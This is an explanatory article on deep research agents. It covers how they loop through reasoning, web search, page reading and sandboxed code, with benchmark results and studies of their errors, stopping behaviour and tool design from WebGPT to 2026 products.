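# Deep research agents: how they combine web search, code and reasoning, and how reliable they are

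## What is a deep research agent?

A deep research agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reasons about a question, searches the web, reads pages, runs code where that helps, and repeats until it can give an answer or write a report with citations. Google launched one in December 2024 and OpenAI in February 2025, and several other companies have followed. People use these agents for work that combines information from many pages, such as comparing competitors in a market, surveying scientific papers or preparing policy briefs.

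### The model, its tools and the program around it

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. Training stores what the model learns in its parameters, which are numbers that normally stay fixed afterward. The model can also use the text it is given, up to a limit called the context window. Companies measure this window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's first Deep Research product had a window of a million tokens, according to *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini* (Citron, 2024).

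By itself, a model only produces text, so it needs a tool call to open a web page. The model writes a request in an agreed format, an ordinary program carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's context window as an observation. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is a simple example. It gave a model a short list of commands. If the model wrote "Search" and a query, the program sent the query to Microsoft's Bing and showed the model the page of results. Other commands followed a link, scrolled, looked for a phrase on the page, or copied out a passage to serve as a reference. Text that matched no command had no effect but still counted as one of the model's permitted actions.

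An agent is a language model that chooses actions, receives their results and continues until it decides to stop. The program that runs this loop is called the scaffold, or harness. It also supplies the instructions and tools and manages the model's memory. In WebGPT, the scaffold handled nearly all of the memory, because the model started each step with a fresh context and had only a written summary of earlier steps. A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the reasoning, tool calls, observations and answer.

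### Memory, a single retrieval, or repeated search

In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI demonstrated its agent on a question from GAIA, a test whose questions have short, checkable answers but take several steps to work out. The agent had to find the one article in the conference proceedings published by *Scientific Reports* in 2012 that did not mention plasmons, which are waves of electrons in a metal, and name the nano-compound it studied.

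To answer from memory, a model would need to have absorbed all the articles in training and then recall which of them lacked a particular word. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why memory is unreliable even for easier questions. A model's knowledge stops updating when training ends, and it may be incomplete, wrong or out of date. When a model lacks an answer, it tends to make one up. Even when its answer is right, it cannot point to the passage that supports it. More training can add knowledge, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which many companies don't release, and it can damage existing abilities.

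Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, lets the model consult documents. A retriever searches a collection for passages that match the question, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages. The owner of the collection can update it without changing the model, and a reader can check the passages. The simplest form searches once and then answers, with no second attempt if the search misses. This works well when a passage in the collection resembles the question. It would probably fail on the plasmon question, because the wanted article is distinguished by a word it does not contain, and a search on the question's wording would tend to bring up the plasmonics papers that the question rules out.

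OpenAI's agent went about it differently. It began with a broad search for nanoparticle papers in the journal and came upon an article on plasmonic crystals, filed under conference proceedings. Some pages did not load properly, so it looked for other ways to reach the text. It then identified four proceedings articles from 2012, noted that some had to go because they mentioned plasmonics, and connected the set with the spring meeting of the European Materials Research Society. From there it searched for that meeting's papers. The question never mentions the society. The agent could search for it only because an earlier result had supplied the name, and no one could have written that query in advance. (OpenAI hid the end of the run so as not to give away the answer.)

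Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from RAG pipelines by whether the model or the designer decides the order of steps. An agent's model chooses during the run whether to retrieve, what to look for and how often, so the agent can spend two steps on one question and sixty on another. A RAG pipeline can also search repeatedly, but its designer fixes the order beforehand, including any loops.

Deep research takes more time and computation than ordinary web search, and many questions don't need it. In *When should I use web search, extended thinking, and Research?*, Anthropic advises users to choose ordinary web search for facts that need one or two tool calls, such as last night's score, and its Research mode for questions that need five or more. OpenAI's help page, *Deep research in ChatGPT*, also recommends plain search for quick facts.

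### Deep search and deep research

Researchers use "deep search" to mean finding a short answer that is hard to locate, like the nano-compound, and "deep research" to mean writing a report from many sources.

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines both kinds of agent with the same minimal set of actions: search the web, fetch a page, or stop. At step *t*, the agent picks its next action based on its history *h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁), which consists of the question *q*, all observations so far and all previous actions. A search returns a ranked list of pages, each with a title, an address and a snippet (a few lines from the page). A fetch returns the page itself. A deep search agent ends with an answer and the evidence for it, while a deep research agent collects a pool of documents *D* and ends with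 a report *r* = *f*(*q*, *D*), where *f* is the model.

The tools are the same, but success is judged differently. A marker can check a short answer against an answer key. For reports, Yu and colleagues name three requirements: the documents in *D* must support the statements, the report must deal consistently with sources that disagree, and it must cover what the user asked for. A report has to meet all three, because it can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out half the question, or cover the whole question but rely on a source that three others contradict.

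The surveys define these terms differently. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, describe a progression from RAG, where the model passively consumes what a retriever returns, to deep search, where the agent plans and explores, to deep research, which adds structured analysis and report writing. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in a survey also called *Deep Research*, use the term much more broadly, to cover three phases. The first, "agentic search", is roughly what others call deep search. The second, "integrated research", produces reports, and in the third the system becomes an "AI scientist" that proposes hypotheses and runs experiments. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Agents*, use a narrower definition that requires a comprehensive output for an open-ended task, which on a strict reading excludes the plasmon question. *Deep Research of Deep Research*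 (2026) criticizes earlier surveys for lacking a clear definition and reducing the idea to search plus report writing.

The same product often both answers short questions and writes long reports. OpenAI sells deep research as a writer of reports "at the level of a research analyst", but the public test scores in its launch announcement came from GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Both tests consist of questions with short answers, so the scores are good evidence that the product can find or work out facts, but weaker evidence of how well it writes a ten-page report.

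### From WebGPT to the products of 2026

WebGPT already had most of the components of a deep research agent. Nakano and colleagues started from GPT-3, which could not operate their text browser, and trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser to answer questions, mostly from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons in which people judged which of two answers was better. The best version generated 64 answers to each question, and a second model, trained on those comparisons, picked the one to submit. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The model had to collect references as it browsed so that the judges would not have to research every question themselves.

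A year later, *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed that a large model could do something similar without special training. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model alternated between written reasoning and actions such as looking up a Wikipedia page. This cycle of reasoning, action and observation is called the ReAct loop, and it is still the basic pattern.

Google released Deep Research to paying users of its Gemini assistant on 11 December 2024. As Citron described it, the system drew up a research plan for the user to revise or approve. It then searched, picked out interesting information, and started a new search based on what it had found. After several rounds, it wrote a report with links to its sources.

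OpenAI's version followed on 2 February 2025 and took between 5 and 30 minutes per task. It used a version of o3, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI had trained this version on browsing and reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behavior that leads to good results. The agent could also run Python code to analyze data and draw graphs. It answered 67.36% of GAIA questions correctly on a single attempt, compared with 63.64% for the previous best system. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that the agent sometimes made up facts or drew wrong inferences, could fail to tell authoritative sources from rumors, and often did not convey how uncertain it was.

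Imitations appeared almost at once. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models, built an open version in about 24 hours that scored 55.15% on GAIA, as Tom's Guide reported in *ChatGPT's powerful 'Deep Research' upgrade got an open source replica*. That was within about twelve points of OpenAI's score, which suggests that the basic design was already fairly well known. Huang and colleagues date agents from Perplexity and Grok to the same month, Microsoft's Copilot Researcher to March 2025 and Kimi-Researcher, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to June. Alibaba has since built Tongyi DeepResearch, a model that specializes in long searches. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists it among the strong performers on deep research tests.

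By late 2026 the main products had become similar. In ChatGPT, the user states what they need and can edit a proposed plan, limit the search to chosen websites, add files or connected apps, and interrupt the run to redirect it. The feature uses OpenAI's latest models by default and can read from connected apps but not change anything in them. Google has offered developers two versions since April 2026, a faster one and a more thorough one called Deep Research Max. In *Deep Research Max*, Haas and Tadepalli (2026) suggest using the thorough version for overnight jobs. Both versions can combine web search with code execution and a customer's private data, or work with web access turned off. Anthropic's equivalent, Research, comes with paid Claude plans and runs searches "that build on each other" (Anthropic, *Use research on Claude*).

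Deep research may not remain a separate product for long. The French AI company Mistral now treats its version as a legacy chat feature and, in its *Deep Research* documentation, directs users to a "skill" of the same name inside Work, a more general part of its service.

### High scores and faulty runs

By mid-2026 the best entry on GAIA had scored higher than people did on the same questions. But researchers who have read the trajectories behind such scores step by step have often found them flawed.

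Yu and colleagues ran MiroThinker-30B, a model that anyone can download, on the text-only questions in GAIA. It answered 63.1% of them correctly and took 4,362 steps, about 42 per question. Only 27.9% of the steps were free of what the researchers call system-level errors, which are faults in how the agent calls its tools or obstacles such as dead links and pages that block automated visitors. Most of the errors were bad choices of tool, such as pasting a web address into a search box when another tool would have opened the page. GPT-5 did much of the judging, so the exact share of error-free steps depends partly on how it classifies mistakes, but the gap between that share and the share of correct answers is large. On BrowseComp, a set of very hard browsing questions, the same model made no such error in 75.1% of its steps but answered only 17% of the questions correctly.

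Error-free steps are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a right answer. Yu and colleagues attribute part of this to recovery, since an agent can often notice that a tool call has failed and try something else, though this makes the run longer. An agent can also misread a page or stop searching too soon even when every tool call works. For reports, the study looked at faults of substance, such as unsupported claims, neglected contradictions and drift from the user's request. It found none of these in 44 of 100 reports from one open system, and none in 13 of 100 from another.

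If a test scores only the final answer, an agent that corrected its mistakes gets the same score as one that reached the right answer through a flawed process. The difference matters more to the reader of a long report, who has no answer key to check it against.

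## How does the loop of reasoning, acting and observing work?

In the notation of Yu and colleagues, the model at step *t* of the loop reads the history *h*ₜ = (*q*, *o*₁…*o*ₜ, *a*₁…*a*ₜ₋₁) and picks the next action *a*ₜ, which can be to search, fetch a page, run code or stop. Unless the model stops, the result of *a*ₜ becomes the next observation, *o*ₜ₊₁. The first observation, *o*₁, comes before any action and contains whatever the scaffold supplies along with the question *q*, such as today's date or a file from the user. It can be empty.

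In ReAct, Yao and colleagues treated reasoning as another kind of action. If *A* is the set of tool actions and *L* is the set of all possible texts, the agent chooses from *A* ∪ *L*. A text from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation, but it stays in the history, where the model can use it later. In a thought, the model might split the question into parts, pick out a fact from a page, or propose new wording after a failed search.

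With a limit of *T* steps, the whole loop fits in a few lines:

```
h = (q, o₁)
for t = 1 to T:
    r, a = model(h)               # r: reasoning, a: next action
    if a is "stop":
        return the answer
    o = result of running a       # search, fetch or code
    h = h + (r, a, o)
return model(h + "answer now")    # no steps left
```

The model has no memory between calls, so *h* has to contain everything the model needs. The last line forces an answer when the steps run out. Some scaffolds instead end the run without an answer, and the question then counts as wrong in a test.

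### An invented example

Suppose a user asks which of two towns, A or B, grew faster between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. The towns, figures and web pages in this example are invented.

| Step | Reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer needs two counts for each town. | Search for town A's census population | A page from the national statistics office, with no figures in the snippet |
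| 2 | The office's page probably has both counts. | Fetch the page | Town A: 41,200 in 2010 and 47,380 in 2020 |
| 3 | Town B is next. | Search for town B's census population | Two snippets: 18,500 for 2010, from the statistics office, and 23,310 for 2020, from a business directory |
| 4 | It is unclear what area the directory's figure covers. | Fetch the office's 2020 table | Town B: 21,090. Metropolitan area of B: 23,310 |
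| 5 | The figure of 21,090 covers the same area as the 2010 count. | Run code to calculate both growth rates | A: 0.150. B: 0.140 |
| 6 | All four counts are for the towns themselves. | Stop | Answer: town A, by 15.0% to 14.0% |

The code divides each town's growth by its starting population, which gives (47,380 − 41,200) / 41,200 = 15.0% for A and (21,090 − 18,500) / 18,500 = 14.0% for B.

The answer depends on step 4. After step 3 the agent already has four numbers. If it went straight to the calculation, it would get (23,310 − 18,500) / 18,500 = 26.0% for B and answer that B grew faster. The code would run without an error, and the agent could cite a source for every number, but it would have compared a town in 2010 with a metropolitan area in 2020. Any 2020 figure for B above 21,275, only 185 more people than the true count, would also flip the answer. Yu and colleagues call relying on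 snippets without opening the pages "surface-level skimming".

### The original ReAct experiments

Yao and colleagues tested the loop on PaLM-540B, a large Google model. Two of their four tests, HotpotQA and FEVER, required factual knowledge. In HotpotQA, the model answers questions that draw on at least two Wikipedia passages. In FEVER, it labels claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The agent had three commands. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, or suggested five similar names if the page did not exist. "Lookup" returned the next sentence that contained a given phrase, and "finish" submitted an answer.

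The prompt contained a few complete, handwritten runs as examples. To make the baselines, the researchers stripped these examples of the actions and observations, the thoughts, or everything except the question and answer. They also tried a majority vote over 21 attempts at reasoning from memory.

| Method | HotpotQA (% exact match) | FEVER (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
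| Reasoning without tools | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning without tools, majority vote | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions without reasoning | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct gives no answer | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote, then ReAct if no answer wins half the votes | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat acting without reasoning on both tests, but on HotpotQA it did slightly worse than reasoning from memory. Combinations of ReAct and reasoning from memory did best, but were still far behind systems trained for these tasks, which reached 67.5% and 89.5%.

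To find out why, the researchers read 200 HotpotQA runs, half from ReAct and half from reasoning without tools. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures without tools and none of ReAct's. Even among correct answers, 14% of the runs without tools relied on something made up, compared with 6% for ReAct. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% without tools, often because the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model struggled to find a better query.

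ReAct did much better on the other two tests, where the model could not rely much on what it had memorized. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, with tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. With the best prompt for each, ReAct completed 71% of the games and the version without thoughts completed 45%. An earlier system trained on expert demonstrations completed 37%. Without thoughts, the agent often lost track of what it had already done. In WebShop, a simulated online store, ReAct bought a suitable product 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

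It is less clear that the thoughts themselves produced these gains. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, reran ALFWorld with altered examples. When they moved all the thoughts to the start of each example instead of spreading them among the actions, GPT-4's success rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, and two versions of GPT-3.5 also improved, but Claude Opus fell from 56.6% to 50%. Replacing the thoughts with an irrelevant stock phrase made little difference to the GPT-3.5 models and helped GPT-4, but it cut Claude Opus to 30%. Success fell sharply when the examples came from a different kind of household task. Verma and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly copying examples that resembled the question. Their conclusion fits the Claude Opus results poorly, but it is a serious objection to the 2022 explanation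 of why thoughts help. The findings don't count against acting and observing, since every version of the agent still did both.

### What has changed since 2022

Agents no longer depend on handwritten examples to call a tool. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (June 2023) introduced models trained to detect when a tool is needed and to write the request in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The developer describes each tool and its inputs, and the model returns the name of a tool with the inputs filled in, so the scaffold no longer has to search free text for a command.

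Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives an example about the weather in Paris. The model's tool call carries an ID, and the developer's program sends back the result with the same ID. The run ends when the model replies with ordinary text and makes no further calls.

Companies now also train models to reason at length, including between tool calls. Anthropic gives the example of a question about revenue that requires a calculator and then a database. A model that reasons only at the beginning goes directly from the calculator's result to the database query, while one that reasons between calls can consider each result before choosing what to do next. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model may still skip reasoning on a given turn.

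The scaffold must also keep this reasoning in the history. The Chinese company MiniMax (2025) found that many applications passed its M2 model the earlier actions and observations but dropped the thoughts, partly because a widely used interface had no way to send them back. When the scaffold kept the thoughts, M2 scored 44.0% on BrowseComp instead of 31.4%, and 75.7% on GAIA instead of 67.9%. These gains suggest that thoughts do improve performance, at least in models trained to use them.

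Many models can now make several tool calls in one step. The action *a*ₜ becomes a set of calls, which the scaffold runs at the same time, and *o*ₜ₊₁ becomes the set of their results. *W&D* (Lin, Liew and colleagues, 2026) compared single and multiple calls per step on 100 BrowseComp questions. With one call per step, the agent answered 66% correctly, cost $102.50 in total and took about 25 minutes per question. With three, it answered 68% correctly, cost $65.70 and took about 15 minutes per question. Eight calls per step gave the best accuracy when the agent was limited to 10 steps, but were less accurate than one call per step when the limit was 100.

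Parallel calls also let an agent check its tools. In one case, a page-reading tool failed to load a PDF about university tuition, and the model that summarized pages for the agent made up a figure. An agent that made one call accepted the figure, while one that made several calls got different figures, recognized that something was wrong and searched again. But calls in the same step cannot build on one another. In the census example, the agent could search for both towns at once, but it had to see the directory's figure before it could check it.

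### How an agent decides to stop

In most scaffolds, the model ends the loop through its output. A ReAct agent writes "finish" and an answer, while newer agents return text with no tool call. No separate component has to confirm that the evidence is sufficient. *DRNOISE* (2026) defines *τ* as the number of searches before the agent stops. The model's choices during the run determine *τ*, and the scaffold only requires that *τ* ≤ *B*, where *B* is the budget.

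The limit on steps matters more than it used to. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, and found that more did not help. BrowseComp questions take many more steps. With one call per step, Lin and colleagues got 44% right with a limit of 10 steps, 55% with 25 and 66% with 100. Raising the limit to 300 gave 67%, and the agent used only about 55 steps on average. *DeepDive* (2025) also reports that accuracy rises with the number of permitted calls. But when its agent tried the same question several times, the attempts that used fewer calls tended to be more accurate, probably because long runs are often those in which the agent has trouble finding the answer.

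An agent can also stop too soon, before it has used up its budget. Deciding when to stop is fairly easy for the census question, which needs exactly four numbers, but a question like "which is the best option?" has no such checklist. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested agents on shopping tasks in which the store controlled the order of the products. The agents often compared a few options, stated that they had searched enough, and bought something acceptable. In the hardest version, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, each time after stopping on the first of 88 pages. Looking at only the first few results is reasonable if they are a fair sample, but the top results of a search often are not.

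Agents can also keep searching for too long. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, gave agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that sometimes returned irrelevant text. After each result, they asked a copy of the agent whether the result was useful, without adding the exchange to the agent's own history. When the tool was broken, the agents they asked called its results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents they compared stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the researchers forced it to answer, it got 114 right from what it already knew.

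Instructions affected when the agents stopped, but mostly did not make that decision depend on the evidence. Small models told they had eight actions usually answered on the eighth. When the researchers doubled the budget, the models answered on the sixteenth, with no gain in accuracy. A reasoning mode made one larger model, Qwen3-32B, answer early even when the tool was about to start working again. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, without help, decided when to stop partly based on the evidence.

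Putting the rule in the scaffold worked. After the agent judged five results in a row useless, the scaffold removed every option except answering. This raised Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across working, broken and recovering tools from 50.1% to 59.8%. The rule has drawbacks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It can cut off a search just before the tool recovers, and an answer from memory may be wrong or out of date. For a cited report, it would often be better to tell the user that the search failed.

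Other scaffolds use measures of their own instead of the agent's judgment. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) scores the usefulness *U* of each search and ends the search at the first step *l* for which

max(*U*ₗ₋ₘ₊₁, …, *U*ₗ) < *δ*

One method stops the search when the last *m* searches have all scored below a threshold *δ*. It can also keep the agent searching if the agent tries to answer while new evidence still seems useful. The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) tracks how much new material each search brings in. If that amount falls, the controller first intervenes to help the agent find new material again, then waits to see whether this helps. It ends the run only after several interventions have failed.

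### Deciding step by step or planning in advance

An agent could avoid many of these decisions by writing a complete plan before it searches. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that works this way. A planner lists all the tool calls, using placeholders for results it does not have yet. For example, it might plan to search for a film's director, store the result as #E1, and then search for the birthplace of #E1. Other components then run the tools, and the model is called a final time to write the answer.

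The main benefit of a fixed plan is that the model reads fewer tokens. In a ReAct loop, the model rereads the history at every step. If each of *k* steps adds *n* tokens, it rereads a total of *nk*(*k* − 1)/2 tokens, not counting the question and instructions. For 40 steps of 2,000 tokens each, that is 1.56 million tokens. A system with a fixed plan reads the same material once, at the end, for a total of 80,000 tokens.

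In tests with GPT-3.5, ReWOO was also slightly more accurate than ReAct. It answered 42.4% of HotpotQA questions correctly, using about 2,000 tokens per question, while ReAct answered 40.8% correctly and used about 9,800. Xu and colleagues examined 100 failures of each method and found bad reasoning in 76 of ReAct's and 51 of ReWOO's. ReAct often tried one tool, switched to another when it failed, and alternated between the two until the context window was full. But that window held only 4,096 tokens, and the questions took about five steps, so the result is weak evidence about current agents on long searches.

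Fixed plans fail when the agent cannot predict what it will find. Xu and colleagues give the example of an ALFWorld task to put a vase in a safe. If the vase's location is unknown, the plan has to list every drawer and shelf. Some of ReWOO's plans also assumed that a page would contain a fact, such as someone's age, and included no alternative if it did not. In the census example, a plan to "find B's population in 2020 and calculate its growth" could easily put 23,310 in the placeholder. The plan would not include a check, because the problem appeared only in the search results.

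*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the ReAct loop for exploratory tasks and advance planning for well-defined ones. Many systems combine the two. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes designs in which a model first divides the task into a few broad goals, and a ReAct agent then pursues each one. The plan gives the agent an overview it would lack if it planned only one step at a time, and the agent can still change its queries as results come in. Google's Deep Research, which asks the user to approve its plan, works similarly.

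## What do search, page reading and code execution each contribute?

Most deep research agents have a search engine, a page reader and code execution, the three tools the agent used in the census example. Some have extras, such as the separate search tool for academic papers in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026).

### Search

Each result from Anthropic's *Web search tool* includes the page's address, title, date of last update and some of its content. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison.

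The user's question is often a poor query, so the agent has to write its own. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) made it possible to measure how much this helps. It pairs 830 questions from BrowseComp with a collection of 100,195 web pages, including about six per question that human annotators confirmed as evidence and many similar pages that don't help. Because the collection never changes, researchers can swap the retriever and keep everything else the same.

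BM25, one of the retrievers they compared, is a long-established formula that scores pages by the words they share with the query. Others turn queries and pages into lists of numbers and look for pages whose numbers are close to the query's, so a page can match without using the same words. The best of these was Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

When the researchers used the whole question as the query, the top 100 results contained 4.7% of the evidence pages with BM25 and 47.7% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. GPT-5 wrote its own queries. It made about 22 searches per question and got five results from each, or roughly 110 in total, which included 61.7% of the evidence pages with BM25 and 79.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. With about the same number of results, rewriting the query found 13 times as much evidence with BM25 and 1.7 times as much with Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

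The better retriever also made every model more accurate:

| Model | Correct with BM25 (%) | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5 | 10.4 |

When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence pages directly, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-32B answered 83.3%. Both models could usually work out the answer from the evidence but failed to find that evidence on their own. Qwen3-32B averaged less than one search per question.

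A collection of 100,000 pages is tiny compared with the web. Adding about 9.7 million pages cut Qwen3-32B's accuracy with the better retriever from 10.4% to 7.1%, but the researchers did not repeat this test with the strongest models they tested elsewhere. Later work, such as *CORE* (2026), also uses a version of the benchmark with a much larger web collection.

For the live web, OpenRouter's *BrowseComp* compares search providers with the model held fixed. OpenRouter, which sells access to models and search services, also varied how many turns the agent had for searching. These are some of its results, with a leading score from August 2026:

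| Model | Search provider | 1 turn (% correct) | 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Perplexity | 35.8 | 66.5 | 89.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Parallel | 30.8 | 57.8 | 86.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Exa | 29.4 | 52.5 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Perplexity | 33.7 | 57.0 | 74.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Exa | 33.0 | 48.0 | 68.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Parallel | 23.7 | 42.5 | 56.0 |

The number of turns mattered more than the provider. For every model and provider that OpenRouter tested with both 1 turn and 25, the extra turns added 31 to 56 points. With 25 turns, the best and worst providers for a given model were 5 to 18 points apart. These provider gaps are also less certain, because the runs covered different numbers of questions, in some cases only about 100. Claude Opus 5 got 11–12% right when the scaffold searched for the question once before the model began, though this was at a lower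 reasoning setting.

The agents in OpenRouter's test could read only excerpts from search results, so a score of 89% shows that excerpts are often enough to find a short answer. Excerpts are weaker evidence that the answer is right, because they can leave out the date, definition or exception that changes what a figure means, as the directory's snippet about town B did.

An excerpt can also leave out the passage the agent needs. In *Programmatic Search Agents*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced passages through a search system that finds pages and then selects excerpts for the agent. The agent never saw 42.7% of the supporting passages that reached the last stage of selection. In some cases, the results contained no supporting passage even though one of the retrieved pages did. When the researchers added that passage to the results, the agent's success rate rose by 16.7 points and it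 made 64% fewer further searches. An agent therefore can't conclude from an excerpt that a page lacks a fact.

### Page reading

Most page readers download a page, discard the layout and return the text. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives typical sizes of 2,500 tokens for an average web page, 25,000 for a long page of documentation and 125,000 for a research paper in PDF. A model using OpenAI's search tool can open a page and search it for a phrase instead of reading all of it.

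Chen and colleagues tested whether letting an agent open full pages improves its accuracy. In their main tests, the agent received only the first 512 tokens of each search result. With a tool that opened the whole page, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%, and it opened an average of 1.85 pages per question. Qwen3-32B rarely used the tool and improved only from 10.4% to 11.7%. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one page had the answer in its first 512 tokens, so the benefit could be larger for facts that appear late in long documents.

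Some tools give the agent less than the full text. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), the "browser" extracts the text of a page and a second model summarizes it. This saves space, but the agent depends on a summary it can't check. The made-up tuition figure in the last section came from a summarizer like this.

Text extraction also fails on pages that load their content with JavaScript, which Anthropic's web fetch tool does not run. In an informal test described in *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, rhyannonjoy tried the tool on a long programming tutorial and got back little more than the title, a notice and a placeholder for a menu. On another attempt, with a limit of 5,000 tokens, the text broke off in the navigation links before the tutorial began.

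A real browser controlled by software can handle such pages. It runs their JavaScript, and the model reads the result as text or a screenshot. The model can also click, scroll and fill in forms, but each is a separate action, so the run takes longer.

Even a real browser can't open every page. Chen and colleagues used Selenium, a program that controls browsers, to collect the pages that o3 had cited as evidence. They dropped 137 of 1,142 questions because each had at least one page they could not collect. o3 had made up some of the addresses, and other pages were hard to collect automatically.

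Anthropic's tool returns the same error code for any page that fails to load, which may not show whether the page is gone or the site has blocked the agent. The agent can then look for another copy, as OpenAI's agent did in the plasmon search. The tool may also return an outdated saved copy. It extracts text from PDFs but rejects other formats, including images. Extraction can scramble table columns or miss numbers that appear only in a chart, so a model that accepts images may do better with a picture of the page.

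Anthropic lets its page-reading tool open only addresses that came from the user, a search or an earlier page, to make it harder for private data to leak through web addresses. So an agent that has the address of the 2010 census table can't open another year's table just by changing the year in the address.

### Code

The scaffold runs the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can reach, and returns the printed output or an error message. The sandbox in OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* runs JavaScript without direct internet access and keeps nothing between programs. OpenAI also offers a container with a command line, where files and databases can remain between steps (InfoQ, 2026). In the container, the model can extract a few lines from a large file without loading the whole file into the context window.

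Code is useful for exact arithmetic and for repeating an operation many times without skipping an item. *OpenSaC* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asked for six labor statistics for four US states in each month from January to June 2024, or 144 values. The agent searched for suitable sources, then wrote a program that downloaded official data and extracted the monthly records. Without code, the model would have had to copy the values one at a time.

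A program can also call the agent's other tools. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CodeAct, in which models write Python instead of JSON requests, so one action can call several tools, pass results between them or repeat a call for every item in a list. On 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, a version of GPT-4 succeeded 74.4% of the time with code and 52.4% with JSON, and averaged 5.5 turns instead of 7.6. Code gave the best success rate for 12 of the 17 models. On tasks that needed only one call, the same GPT-4 did better with JSON (82.7%) than with code (76.7%), so its gain from code probably came from combining calls.

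Hugging Face's open version of deep research also wrote its actions as code, and its results depended heavily on the model. *HF Open Deep Research*, a Princeton results page, lists the agent's GAIA scores with 15 models and settings, from 19.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 62.8% with GPT-5. Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6%, but its successor, Opus 4.1, scored only 28.5%, which suggests that a scaffold can suit one model much better than another.

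### Letting code search and read

By 2026, laboratories were using code to control search. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this in its own tests. The model can directly call only the code tool. Its programs search and fetch pages, and only what they print enters the context window. A single question can require more than 50 fetches, which at 2,500 tokens per page would otherwise add at least 125,000 tokens to the context.

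Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) isolates part of the benefit of code execution. Anthropic tested two models with search and page reading, with and without code that filtered the results before the model read them.

| Test | Model | Without filtering (%) | With filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
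| BrowseComp, accuracy | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3 | 61.6 |
| DeepSearchQA, F1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.6 | 59.4 |
| DeepSearchQA, F1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.8 | 77.3 |

DeepSearchQA questions can have many correct answers, and the F1 score penalizes both leaving out correct answers and including wrong ones. Filtering cut input tokens by an average of 24%, but it did not always save money, because the model has to write the filtering code. Total token use, weighted by price, fell for Sonnet but rose for Opus.

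In June 2026 the search company Perplexity introduced Search as Code, a similar design in which the model writes its own search procedure in Python. The Decoder's *Perplexity's "Search as Code" lets AI models write their own search pipelines* describes it as a replacement for the usual loop of one query at a time.

Qian and colleagues separated the benefit of writing programs from the benefit of having more tools. They built three agents on the same search system and ran each with five models. On BrowseComp-Plus, the first agent, which could only write queries, got an average of 47.9% right. The second could also control the steps after the query, such as filtering results and choosing excerpts, but only through separate calls, and it averaged 48.1%. The third combined those steps in programs and averaged 55.5%.

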